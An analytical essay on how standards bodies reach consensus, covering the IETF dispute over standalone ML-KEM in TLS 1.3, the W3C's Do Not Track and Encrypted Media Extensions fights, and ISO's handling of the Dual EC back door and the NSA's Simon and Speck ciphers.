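On 1 April 2025 the other two chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked whether the group should adopt the draft. Adoption would make it a group project but would not approve its text. The call was due to close just before midnight UTC on 15 April, but Turner announced consensus at least four hours early and gave no reasons. In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Bernstein (2025) began his reply "Um, what?" and asked how the chairs had reached their conclusion. Jivsov's objection arrived about an hour later, still before the deadline.

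Bernstein counted 20 people in favour, two in favour on conditions and seven against. Wouters counted 23 in favour, six against and one ambivalent. The counts differ because Wouters included both conditional supporters and Connolly herself among those in favour, and because he and Bernstein interpreted Thomas Bellebaum's position differently. Bellebaum had written that he "would not support adoption of non-hybrids". Wouters recorded him as preferring not to adopt but able to live with adoption. On either count, about three-quarters were in favour.

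Bernstein says that is too few because general agreement means nearly everyone. He also says chairs must document why they overrode each objection. By Resnick's test, the share of supporters matters less than whether the group has answered the objections. Wouters conceded that most supporters had not explained why they wanted the draft, which he called typical.

Wouters's own review, more than six months after the adoption call, responded to the objections one by one, with mixed success. He noted that ML-KEM had no known flaw and that the IETF was not withdrawing the older methods, which are also used on their own. He found it odd to demand an urgent move to quantum-resistant algorithms while warning that they might be unsound. But a hybrid is the sensible choice for anyone who worries about both quantum computers and flaws in the new algorithms. Opponents also said that outsiders treat any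 RFC as an endorsement. Wouters replied that the group should decide without regard to how outsiders might read an RFC, which does not answer the objection.

Shared employers do not explain the majority. Bernstein's list identifies three supporters as staff of NIST, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Without them, 19 of the remaining 26 people (73%) were in favour. Shared customers are harder to allow for, because several unconnected firms may back a draft when the same agency buys from all of them. The IETF has no rule on how much a chair should discount such support. Customer demand is a fair reason to document how to use an algorithm, but it has no bearing on whether the algorithm is safe.

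### Three last calls

The chairs opened the group's first last call on the draft in November 2025. Salowey reported in December that the largest number of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal number opposed publishing it at all. He and Turner found no consensus and asked Connolly to add text on the reasons to prefer a hybrid. The chairs thus decided against the position with the most support, although Bernstein accuses them of replacing consensus with majority voting.

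The chairs opened a second last call in February 2026. On his blog, Bernstein (cr.yp.to, 2026) counted 22 people against publication and 21 in favour, with names and links. The chairs did not declare consensus, and in June they opened a third call. In *WG Last Call*, Salowey (2026) promised to drop the draft if the third call failed, and asked people not to repeat old arguments.

He also noted that the group had agreed to mark the main hybrid, but not the standalone versions, as recommended in the public registry. It had also decided to forbid reusing a key share across connections, which the TLS 1.3 specification had only discouraged. ETSI's variant for the banks depended on reuse, and Mattsson had made his support for adoption conditional on a ban. The standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi had written that they needed a stable document to cite.

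Bernstein objected that each new call forced dissenters to turn up and repeat themselves. The banks' proposal ended when the chairs found no consensus for it in 2018, while this draft came back twice. The draft did change between calls, but the chairs' decision to keep asking still burdened the objectors.

By July each side was accusing the other of recruiting supporters. On his campaign page on cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accused the NSA of "packing the room", citing a message from Jenkins, who he said had never before appeared on the group's list. He conceded that the rules allow this and urged readers to join the list and object. Andrew Lee's *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), posted to another mailing list, publicised the call and set out the arguments against the draft. Wouters compared Lee's appeal to ballot stuffing at an organisation "that doesn't even have a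 ballot box". Gutmann wrote that the process "looks like a vote, walks like a vote and quacks like a vote". He thought standalone ML-KEM was a bad idea but expected the IETF to publish it.

Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. The security consultant Marin Ivezic reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Filtering the responses this way was a reasonable answer to recruitment by either side. But when Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team, asked for the numbers and the method, Salowey replied that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but the refusal was a mistake, and he is right about the refusal. The share in support was smaller than at adoption, so the finding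 of consensus must rest on a judgment that the group had answered the remaining objections, and outsiders can't check that judgment from the chairs' figure.

#### Moderation

Chairs also moderate the mailing list. Bernstein says they blocked his notices of two complaints in the winter of 2025–26, and they moderated him again during the third last call. One participant in the July thread defended the moderation, saying that Bernstein repeatedly refuses to follow the list's rules. An opponent of the draft replied that the chairs had objected to a footnote, not to Bernstein's arguments. The footnote was probably a notice limiting what the IETF could do with his text, since he had attached similar notices to his appeals.

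An organisation that works by public email needs the right to reproduce that email, so the rule is sound. Bernstein had also stated his case in the last call (2026) on 27 June, so the chairs already had his arguments. Even so, restricting the best-known critic halfway through the deciding call hurt the result's credibility more than enforcing the rule justified.

### How far an appeal reaches

Someone who disputes a chair's decision must raise it first with the chairs, then the Area Directors, then the steering group (the IESG), and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate panel of senior participants. Bernstein went through every stage.

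In June 2025, Wouters refused to process the first complaint because Bernstein's email account could demand a $250 payment from unknown senders and because he had withheld rights to his text that contributors must grant. In its response to *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG ruled on 1 October that the missing rights justified the refusal but the email account did not. It did not consider whether consensus had existed, and told Bernstein to file again. It also issued new rules on the format of appeals that day, which Wouters cited six days later when he rejected the revised complaint.

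After another attempt, the IESG (2025) identified the main question, whether the chairs had been right to call rough consensus, and sent it to Wouters. He ruled the next day that they had. Bernstein had waited nearly five months for a ruling on the substance, and it came from the official whose refusals he was appealing. In a reply on the IETF list (2025) that April, Wouters had already dismissed the idea of "basic flaws" in standalone ML-KEM. The first last call opened four days after his ruling.

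The IAB denied the final appeal on 30 June 2026. Its later clarification, which Wouters (2026) reposted in the July thread, shows that the review was narrow. The IAB had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion under the rules, and it had not ruled on whether consensus was absent. Its one criticism was that Wouters's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", and it added that this was not a finding of bad faith. Under Bradner's 1996 rules, the IAB's decision is final on whether the IETF followed its procedures.

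Ivezic knew of no appeal against the July finding as of 1 August. The IESG invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August and then approved the draft. In early November 2026 the draft was waiting for the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication. It will be an Informational RFC, which is not a standard, whereas the specification of the hybrids is a Proposed Standard. The registry marks the standalone versions "N". *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) now quotes the definition of that mark, which is that the IETF "has made no statement about the suitability" of the method, but buyers who check only that the method has an RFC will miss this.

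Bernstein's appeals led to a correction to the record and a reasoned account of the adoption decision, which the chairs had not given. They could not lead to a fresh judgment of the decision itself, because the reviewers asked only whether the chairs had stayed within their discretion, which is very wide under rough consensus. Objectors got more from the last calls, where they could change the text. After the July finding, for example, Jacob Appelbaum's objection led Connolly to add a warning that ML-KEM reveals raw output from one side's random-number generator to the other.

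## Do Not Track and Encrypted Media Extensions at the W3C

Two disputes at the W3C in the 2010s divided its members by how they made their money, whereas the disputes over TLS were mostly between engineers who disagreed about risk. Advertisers and privacy advocates argued for years over a browser setting called Do Not Track and ended with documents that few websites followed. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface for playing copy-protected video, became a W3C standard in 2017 although a large minority of members opposed it, many because it left security researchers open to lawsuits.

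### A signal that websites could ignore

When a browser requests a page, it also sends a few lines of information called headers. Do Not Track adds one header. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) gives it two values, 1 for a user who doesn't want tracking and 0 for a user who allows it. A browser sends neither until the user has chosen. Many pages also load advertisements or measurement code from other companies, which can recognise the same browser on many sites and build a history of what its user reads. The browser sends those companies the header too, and they can say in a reply header whether they are tracking.

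The Do Not Track signal is a request and does not block tracking. While the W3C was working on it, no law required websites to honour it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act only against companies that broke a public promise to comply. It is therefore a privacy case that should be judged by deployment.

W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), by Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, traces Do Not Track to a 2007 paper in which ten consumer groups asked for a national list like the one Americans join to stop telemarketing calls. Browser makers began adding tracking controls in late 2010, after pressure from the FTC. The W3C set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in 2011, and Schunter and Swire chaired it in 2013.

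### The working group

By early 2014 the group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts who paid no fee. The organisations included Google and Yahoo, which earned money from targeted advertising, and the browser makers Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. Privacy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also took part, as did a representative of the European Union's data protection regulators.

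The advertising industry had overlapping representation in the working group. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade associations, took part alongside its own member associations and some of their member companies. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page of former participants lists five people from one of those associations, the Network Advertising Initiative, and two from EFF. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who joined as an invited expert and opposed the advertisers, thought they wanted many participants mainly to make it very hard for the group to agree on anything they disliked. Some people on the industry side had a different complaint, that only large multinationals could afford to take part.

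In 2014 W3C membership cost a large American company more than $68,000 a year, a non-profit or smaller firm $7,900, and the smallest enterprises $2,250. The time required was a greater burden than the fees. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically ninety minutes long, and eight in-person meetings that mostly lasted several days. Companies paid lawyers and lobbyists to attend, while most of the advocates had to find the time themselves.

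Nobody was sure whose agreement the group needed. W3C's rules called for consensus, with majority votes as a last resort. Mayer recalled that the chairs at first wanted agreement from the companies that tracked people, the browser makers, and user advocates, which gave each of the three blocs a veto.

### What counts as tracking

Agreement looked possible at the start. At a workshop in Princeton in April 2011, before the group existed, the organisers asked people to hum for one of three definitions of tracking, and the room divided fairly evenly. The organisers then asked which definition would be unacceptable as a starting point, the kind of question Resnick prefers. Nobody objected to the middle one, a broad definition with exceptions.

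The objections came later, when the group had to decide what companies would stop doing. Advertisers took Do Not Track to mean that a company would stop using a person's browsing history to choose advertisements. Consumer groups and the FTC took it to mean that the company would also stop collecting most of that history.

By the summer of 2013 the group had two rival texts. The chairs' draft defined tracking as keeping or using data after a page had loaded, if the company could tie that data to a particular user, browser or device. It then listed permitted uses. The DAA's text covered only the addresses of sites a person had visited, and only if a company kept them linked to that person or device.

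Shane Wiley of Yahoo explained in dozens of emails what the DAA's text would allow. Suppose an advertising network recognises a browser by a cookie, a small file that holds the number 1234, and notices that the browser has visited several florists and a page about off-road vehicles. The network deletes the page addresses but keeps a score of 14 for buying flowers and 4 for off-road vehicles, both attached to number 1234. Under the DAA's definition this was no longer tracking, so the network could keep updating the scores and using them to choose advertisements even if the user had switched on Do Not Track.

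CDT's Justin Brookman replied that browsing history is sensitive because of the content of the pages, and that a company could record that content in detail without keeping a single address. Aleecia McDonald, a former chair of the group, said that the proposal restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out scheme. Some businesses also objected. An association of online publishers, whose members deal directly with their readers, said that people who had turned the setting on would not expect targeted advertisements.

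EFF, Mozilla and Stanford researchers had offered a compromise in 2012 that would let advertisers target groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, as long as the cookie couldn't single out anyone in the group. The industry was willing to target groups but insisted on keeping a unique number for each browser. It also wanted to keep detailed records for fraud detection, for proof that advertisements had appeared, and for accounting, in the last case for up to seven years. Because companies would have kept those records in the same database as their marketing data, several advocates concluded that little would change.

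### Internet Explorer turns the signal on

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, called this "a step backwards in consumer choice" the same day in *"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012). Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, replied in *To Track or Not to Track?* that every setting needs some default and that privacy was the better one. He cited a survey in which 68% of respondents disliked targeted advertising because they didn't want companies to track and analyse their behaviour.

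That June, the working group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. In October, as Out-Law News (2012) reported, the DAA announced that its members could ignore signals a browser maker had set. The DAA had promised at a White House event in February to build the signal into its own scheme within nine months.

The change happened because advertisers were willing to honour opt-out requests only while few people made them. By April 2013 fewer than two million Americans, under 1% of the population, had used the industry's own opt-out. In July Mike Zaneis, the Interactive Advertising Bureau's general counsel, told the group that 20 to 25% of users were sending the signal and that he expected the figure to approach 50% soon. He said the industry had once been ready to treat the signal as an opt-out but that this was "no longer tenable".

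Participants from both sides later said that trust collapsed when Microsoft made its decision. Some suspected that Microsoft wanted to hurt Google, which depended far more on advertising. Microsoft (2015) later announced that new versions of Windows would no longer switch the signal on by default, so that websites could not use the default as a reason to disregard it. Websites still did not adopt the signal, so the default cannot fully explain why they disregarded it.

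### The advertisers leave

On 15 July 2013 the chairs chose their own draft over the DAA's as the basis for further work. Mastria (2013), the DAA's managing director, withdrew the alliance from the group on 17 September. He complained that after two years the group had not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused Swire of abandoning W3C procedure. Mayer, one of his opponents, had resigned with a similar complaint, that "this is the absence of process".

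Swire had already left to join a presidential review of US intelligence agencies. In his reply, W3C's chief executive, Jaffe (2013), passed on a message from Swire saying the alliance had chosen his actions as "the most convenient excuse" for leaving. Some of the associations on the alliance's board stayed in the working group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The following year, the alliance asked the W3C to stop the work altogether (Associations Now, 2014).

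The group carried on and finished its documents. Fielding and Singer's specification defined tracking to cover data about a person's activity across sites under different control, but did not specify what a website had to do on receiving the signal. A website could name whichever set of rules it claimed to follow. The group's own rules, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), let the site a person chose to visit go on collecting data. Other companies on the page had to stop, except for purposes such as billing, security and limiting how often someone saw the same advertisement. A company that ignored the signal was supposed to admit it and give its reasons.

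By June 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), all the major browsers could send the header. The group had been considering whether the signal could record people's consent under the EU's new privacy law, but W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) had assigned it only a tenth of one staff member's time. The group closed in January 2019 and published both documents as Notes, a status that does not imply endorsement by the W3C's members. Fielding and Singer explained that deployment was insufficient and that there was no sign of more to come.

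Before Do Not Track, the W3C had a warning in P3P, a format it published in 2002 for privacy policies that a browser could read and compare with its user's wishes. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted false policies so that the browser would accept their cookies. P3P completed the standards process but still failed because, like Do Not Track, it relied on the honesty of the websites it was supposed to restrain.

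### How a browser plays a locked film

Film studios license their work to streaming services on condition that viewers can't easily copy it. The software that enforces this is called digital rights management (DRM). Browsers used to leave DRM to plug-ins, which users had to install separately. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) gives web pages a standard way to work with DRM inside the browser.

The browser contains, or downloads, a closed component called a content decryption module. When a page loads an encrypted film, the module produces a licence request, which code on the page sends to the streaming company's server. The code passes the reply back to the module, which decrypts the film. The W3C standardised the exchange between page and browser but left the module to its manufacturer. Slashdot's *HTML5 DRM Standard Is a Go* lists Netflix, Microsoft, Google and Apple among the main supporters.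 The last three made browsers and also sold or streamed video.

The legal difficulty comes from laws that restrict bypassing DRM, such as Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and similar rules in the European Union and Canada. These laws can apply even to someone who has no interest in copying a film. EFF (2017) argued that they allowed W3C members to silence researchers who found flaws in their products. For example, someone who wants to know whether a module reveals a person's viewing habits may have to take it apart, and its manufacturer may then threaten to sue. The United States grants exemptions for security research, but it reviews them every three years, and at the time they covered only some kinds of device.

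This risk existed before the W3C's work, because the same laws already protected the DRM in plug-ins. But the W3C was now approving a design that would put a legally protected component into ordinary browsers, and EFF could bargain over that approval.

### The covenant

EFF, which had opposed DRM on the web from the start, offered to drop its objection to EME if the W3C extended its intellectual property rules to deter members from using DRM laws in connection with the standard (InfoQ, 2017). The W3C already had a model in its patent rules, under which companies that work on its specifications promise not to charge royalties on patents needed to implement them. Under the covenant, they would also have given up lawsuits based on anti-circumvention laws alone, but they could still have sued people who infringed copyright.

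EFF tried to use the group's need for a new charter as leverage. In a letter to members' representatives, EFF noted that a diverse set of members had objected to the last renewal, and it asked the representatives to commit to objecting to the next one unless it included the covenant.

Tim Berners-Lee, who as Director then had the final say, approved EME on 6 July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) answers seven objections on subjects including free software, disabled users and archiving. On the covenant, it explains that the Director had been sympathetic, but that staff had tried several times and failed to find a version members could support. Members had backed the work at the start with no mention of a covenant, and the group had met its technical requirements. The Director did not think it right for "a minority of Members"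 to block the result. He regarded changing the law as outside the scope of a technical organisation.

The decision did recommend that companies not use the DMCA against people who study the security or privacy of EME, and it invited them to adopt a set of best practices, but neither was binding. The decision did not explain why individual companies had refused the covenant. Some may have wanted to keep the legal threat, while others may have doubted that a web standards body should limit its members' rights under copyright law.

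#### Plug-ins and sandboxes

EME's defenders had a serious security argument. Plug-ins brought their own code and flaws into the browser, and users had to install them and keep them up to date. With EME, a browser can run the decryption module in a sandbox, which limits what the module can reach. The specification also forbids the module to contact the network on its own and requires a way for users to clear the data it stores. This is an improvement over the plug-ins of 2012.

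EFF replied that a sandbox protects users only if it works, and that outsiders must be free to attack it to find out whether it does. The Director partly conceded this, acknowledging in the decision that, because the modules are closed, the specification "cannot technically enforce a complete protection for users". A researcher can read the code of an open-source browser's sandbox without breaking any digital lock, but checking what the module does inside the sandbox is harder, and the law obstructs that work.

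The W3C compared EME with plug-ins, while EFF compared it with EME plus a covenant. The covenant would not have weakened the sandbox, so the case for EME was no reason to reject the covenant. The strongest argument for proceeding without one was that companies could have continued with EME outside the W3C, which would then have lost its influence over the privacy rules.

### The vote and the resignation

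Philippe Le Hégaret, who managed the W3C's standards work, told the mailing list that the Director had to publish dissenting views and respond to them at least 14 days before a standard came out, and that members could appeal. EFF appealed on 12 July and asked for a poll on whether members should negotiate a covenant before EME became a standard.

Members never voted on that question. Mercier (2017), writing for the W3C, announced that more than 5% of members had asked for an appeal, enough to trigger a vote in which members could approve the Director's decision, reject it or abstain. A member who wanted both EME and the covenant had to choose between them, so the ballot is a poor measure of support for the covenant.

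The W3C's announcement, as quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau, reported 108 votes in favour, 57 against and 20 abstentions, so 58.4% of the 185 members that took part were in favour. Without the abstentions, about 65.5% were in favour and 34.5% against. The comparison with ISO is loose, but on those proportions the decision would have narrowly missed ISO's two-thirds threshold and clearly exceeded its limit of a quarter against.

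Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017) drew attention to the confidential ballot, which kept members' customers and the public from seeing how each company had voted. EFF resigned from the W3C on 18 September, the day the W3C published the standard. LWN (2017) quoted the letter in which EFF accused the W3C of giving browsers used by billions of people a "legally unauditable attack-surface".

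The phrase was too strong, because outsiders could audit at least part of the system. In 2023 the French researchers Gwendal Patat, Mohamed Sabt and Pierre-Alain Fouque published a study of Widevine, Google's decryption module, whose messages they had to reverse-engineer. They found that many browsers handed over a device identifier without asking the user, despite the privacy guidance in the specification. This was the kind of fault that EFF had wanted researchers to be free to look for. The study doesn't show how many other researchers the law discouraged. A researcher who drops a project after talking to a lawyer rarely publishes anything about it, so even a complete list of lawsuits would understate the effect.

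### Who could afford to wait

Tracking remained legal and profitable while the Do Not Track group negotiated. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, argued that the industry would therefore do best if the group reached no agreement, and that its best strategy was to stall. A consensus process favors a party that benefits from the status quo, because it only has to withhold agreement. The banks that wanted to change TLS 1.3, by contrast, had to persuade others to agree.

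Hanff's account is one-sided and overstates the unity of the industry, whose members also competed with one another. Mayer's observations are more useful because they suggest when blocking agreement stops benefiting a party. The advocates made concessions when Microsoft's default threatened the talks. The advertisers hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed ready to act on their own, as Mozilla did when it announced plans in February 2013 to block many tracking cookies.

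A firmer chair or a majority vote would have produced a document sooner, but the advertisers could still have ignored it. They lost the argument over the text in July 2013, and their business was unaffected. Users got protection from measures that did not need the advertisers' consent. Apple and Mozilla eventually blocked many tracking cookies by default. A later browser signal, Global Privacy Control, works much like Do Not Track, but California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a request not to sell the user's data.

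Delay would have helped the objectors to EME, but the W3C didn't allow it. The covenant would have limited members' ability to sue, while most of the benefit would have gone to people without a vote. Security researchers, like the outsiders who test AI models, seldom belong to the standards body whose members could sue them. EFF's vote counted as much as Netflix's, and 57 members voted against the Director's decision, so members sometimes side with outsiders. But the W3C required consensus to add the covenant, while a 58% vote was enough to publish EME without it.

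## Dual EC, Simon and Speck, and Office Open XML at ISO

At ISO, an engineer who objects to a text has to persuade a national body, which casts its country's single vote. In 2005 SC 27, the security subcommittee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produced a standard that included Dual EC, a random-number generator that very probably had a back door for the NSA. In 2018 the same subcommittee rejected Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers that the NSA had designed.

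### The weakness in Dual EC

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys that nobody can guess. They feed a little physical randomness to an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and changes it after every output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later output and any keys made from it.

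Dual EC relies on two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point. From a state *s*, the generator outputs one coordinate of *s*Q and takes one coordinate of *s*P as its next state. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work out *s* from *s*Q.

That protection fails if the person who chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. Multiplying the output by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which is the generator's next state. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 candidates, which a computer can do quickly. Someone who creates the two points together can easily arrange to know *d*. To find *d*, anyone else would have to solve the problem that elliptic curve security depends on.

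In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe how they and other researchers tried this on real software. Nobody outside the NSA knows its *d*, if it has one, so the researchers substituted their own points and attacked TLS connections. A TLS server sends some random data unencrypted at the start of each connection, which gives the attacker the output to work from. With 16 processors, the attack took a few seconds against one version of BSAFE, RSA Security's library, and about an hour against another. It took up to three hours against Microsoft's library.

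### How it got into the standards

In 2003 SC 27 was well into drafting a standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it, and most of the 150 or so comments were small corrections. The United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and came from an unfinished draft by X9, an American committee for financial-industry standards. Bernstein and colleagues write that "ISO did what the United States told it to do." The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 18031, came out in 2005 with Dual EC included.

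The replacement still had to pass later ballots, so other countries did accept it. But they were voting on a long text with several generators, supplied by the country with the most expertise in the subject.

In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) argue that the NSA took Dual EC to X9 and ISO to avoid scrutiny. NIST's drafts attract academic cryptographers, but X9 charges fees that keep most universities out, and ISO admits only national bodies. X9 and ISO also sell their standards, and Bernstein and colleagues think the prices are high enough to interfere with public evaluation. When NIST took up Dual EC, it relied on work X9 had already done.

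Closed membership delayed criticism from outside, but several insiders saw the problem early. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked a safer way of generating it and forbidden him to discuss the idea in public. Anyone with that private key could work out *d*. In January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in X9, filed for a patent covering the back door and ways to avoid it. Niels Ferguson, co-author of the 1999 review of IPsec and by then at Microsoft, reported the problem to X9 the same year.

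The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for government validation. NIST added an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points but advised them not to. Its validation rules also required the NSA's points, so a vendor that took the safer course of generating its own would have lost the certificate needed to sell to federal agencies.

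Outside researchers found a second fault in 2006. Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that Dual EC's output was not properly random. The obvious repair, discarding more of each output, would also have made the back door impractical. NIST published the standard that June without the repair.

In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow described the possible back door at a major cryptography conference, and in November Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Earlier that year it had added a step that made the back door usable in more situations, officially to protect past output if somebody stole the generator's state. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page by some of the same researchers,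 notes the same change in ISO/IEC 18031, so ISO kept Dual EC in a revision that followed NIST's.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days and removed it in April 2014, nearly eight years after publishing it. By then more than 50 validated products included it. It was also the default in RSA Security's BSAFE, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that he had told the standard's authors that nobody else would use something so slow and ugly. The reported payment is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

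### What the review blamed

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes separate reports by outside experts who questioned NIST's staff. The report by the cryptographer Bart Preneel lists the causes that NIST itself identified: it had trusted the NSA too much, the X9 group had been insular, and nobody had properly documented or resolved important objections that people raised repeatedly.

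Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, added that NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time. He also blamed committees' habit of accepting a seemingly harmless proposal from one strong-willed member. The same habit had helped the Sun Microsystems engineer whose option survived in IPsec. NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgment, but it kept too much of X9's compromise text.

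Felten's best point came from a NIST staff member, who said that NIST had asked whether there was a back door when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The committee already knew enough in 2005 to answer the second question, without accusing the NSA of anything. Preneel also dismissed the NSA's argument about protecting existing investment. Two computers can communicate even if they use different random-number generators, so changing the points would not have broken anything.

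Preneel found NIST negligent but could not tell, without the original documents, whether it had been complicit. Felten thought NIST had acted in good faith. Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, told fellow cryptographers that NIST had many reasons to reject or change the algorithm.

#### An adviser with two jobs

US law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which protects government communications and also intercepts other people's. The NSA's advice has sometimes made standards stronger. In the 1970s it changed part of the Data Encryption Standard, and academics later discovered that the change protected the cipher against an attack they had not known about. The NSA also pressed for a 56-bit key, which was too short to stay secure for long. It explained neither change at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether each was meant to protect communications or make them easier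 to intercept.

The committee wanted NIST to keep consulting the NSA, but with enough experts of its own to assess the agency's advice and reject it when necessary. It also favoured open competitions where they were suitable. NIST finished revising its procedures in March 2016. Kostyuk and Landau found that NIST had largely kept its international standing, partly because it admitted its mistakes and partly because no other body had both the staff and the reputation for fairness to replace it. The review covered only NIST, and the committee had no say over ISO.

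### Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013, three months before the newspaper reports. Both are families of block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of fixed size by repeating a simple scrambling step, called a round, dozens of times. The NSA designed them for cheap devices with little computing power, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. In October 2014 SC 27's cryptography working group took up a proposal to add them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard for such lightweight ciphers. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a blog post from the business school ESMT, points out that the standard already contained two ciphers and that the NSA had published Simon and Speck without a security analysis or an explanation of the design.

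The group met in private, and most of the detail about its meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, by two of those experts (Ashur and Luykx, 2018), presented the outcome to other cryptographers as a victory. The opponents' side is therefore better documented than the NSA's, though the ballot figures don't depend on their accounts.

Of the four countries that answered the first request for views, Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, and Germany and Norway objected. A meeting in April 2015 considered these answers. It extended the study and also allowed a preliminary draft, but recorded no decision on whether to include the ciphers. Two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, and they later told objectors that the group had already made that decision.

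#### Questions without answers

Cipher designers normally publish a rationale, which sets out the attacks they tried and the reasons for each choice. When the experts asked for one in October 2015, one of the editors replied that providing it was not the designers' job. Participants remember that somebody also raised Dual EC. Debby Wallner, an NSA expert who had also worked on Dual EC, called it the elephant in the room and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

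The designers released a paper in 2017, after several countries had voted against the ciphers because there wasn't one. Much of the argument that followed was about the number of rounds. A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that the best attack cannot reach, and the designers wrote that every version had a margin above 25%. The opponents tried to reproduce this from figures in the paper.

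Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. The designers estimated that the best single path for one standard type of attack reaches 37 rounds. They allowed up to 50% more because many paths can reinforce one another, plus one round that an attacker can add at each end. This comes to between 57 and 58 rounds and leaves a margin of about 15%. The designers then reduced the 50% allowance to 25%, explaining that the first figure had been a very conservative upper bound. This raises the margin to 29%, which agrees with their claim. But the result depends almost entirely on the allowance, and they based the new one partly on internal analysis that outsiders could not see.

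At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, the experts asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer either question.

The designers did have a case, since academics had studied both ciphers for four years and had broken only versions with fewer rounds, with no practical attack on the full ciphers. NSA officials told Reuters, "We firmly believe they are secure." They wanted government suppliers to use the ciphers and thought this more likely if ISO adopted them. An intelligence agency may also have legitimate reasons for not discussing what it knows about breaking codes. A standards body can accept that and still decline to recommend the agency's ciphers, especially when it has alternatives whose designers answer questions.

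#### Three ballots

In the first formal ballot, which closed in February 2017, 15 countries approved the ciphers, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained. Excluding abstentions, 65.2% of votes were in favour, just short of the two-thirds that ISO's rules treat as sufficient when consensus is in doubt. Changing one vote to approval would have met that threshold.

The editors had already dropped the versions with 48-bit blocks, and in a further concession they dropped every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits. Ciphers with short blocks begin to leak information after encrypting a certain amount of data with one key, about 100 megabytes for 48-bit blocks. The concession removed a real weakness, but also the versions on which the designers had based most of their claims about efficiency.

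The second ballot met the threshold, with 15 votes to 7 (68.2% in favour), but a meeting of the working group decided that sustained opposition on substantial issues remained and ordered another ballot. The third went 14 to 8 (63.6%). In Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted for a fourth ballot and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation. The working group stated that it made its decision because the ciphers did not have the confidence that a standard needs, and that it was not judging their security.

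### Rules or people

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced that ISO had published two standards for the same ciphers in November 2018, seven months after the meeting in Wuhan. The standards came from SC 31, the subcommittee for automatic identification, and cover the radio tags that shops and warehouses attach to goods. The Simon standard allows several block lengths, whereas the proposal that failed in SC 27 had been narrowed to one. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. Both subcommittees belong to the same joint committee and follow the same procedures, so a difference in rules cannot explain why only one accepted the ciphers.

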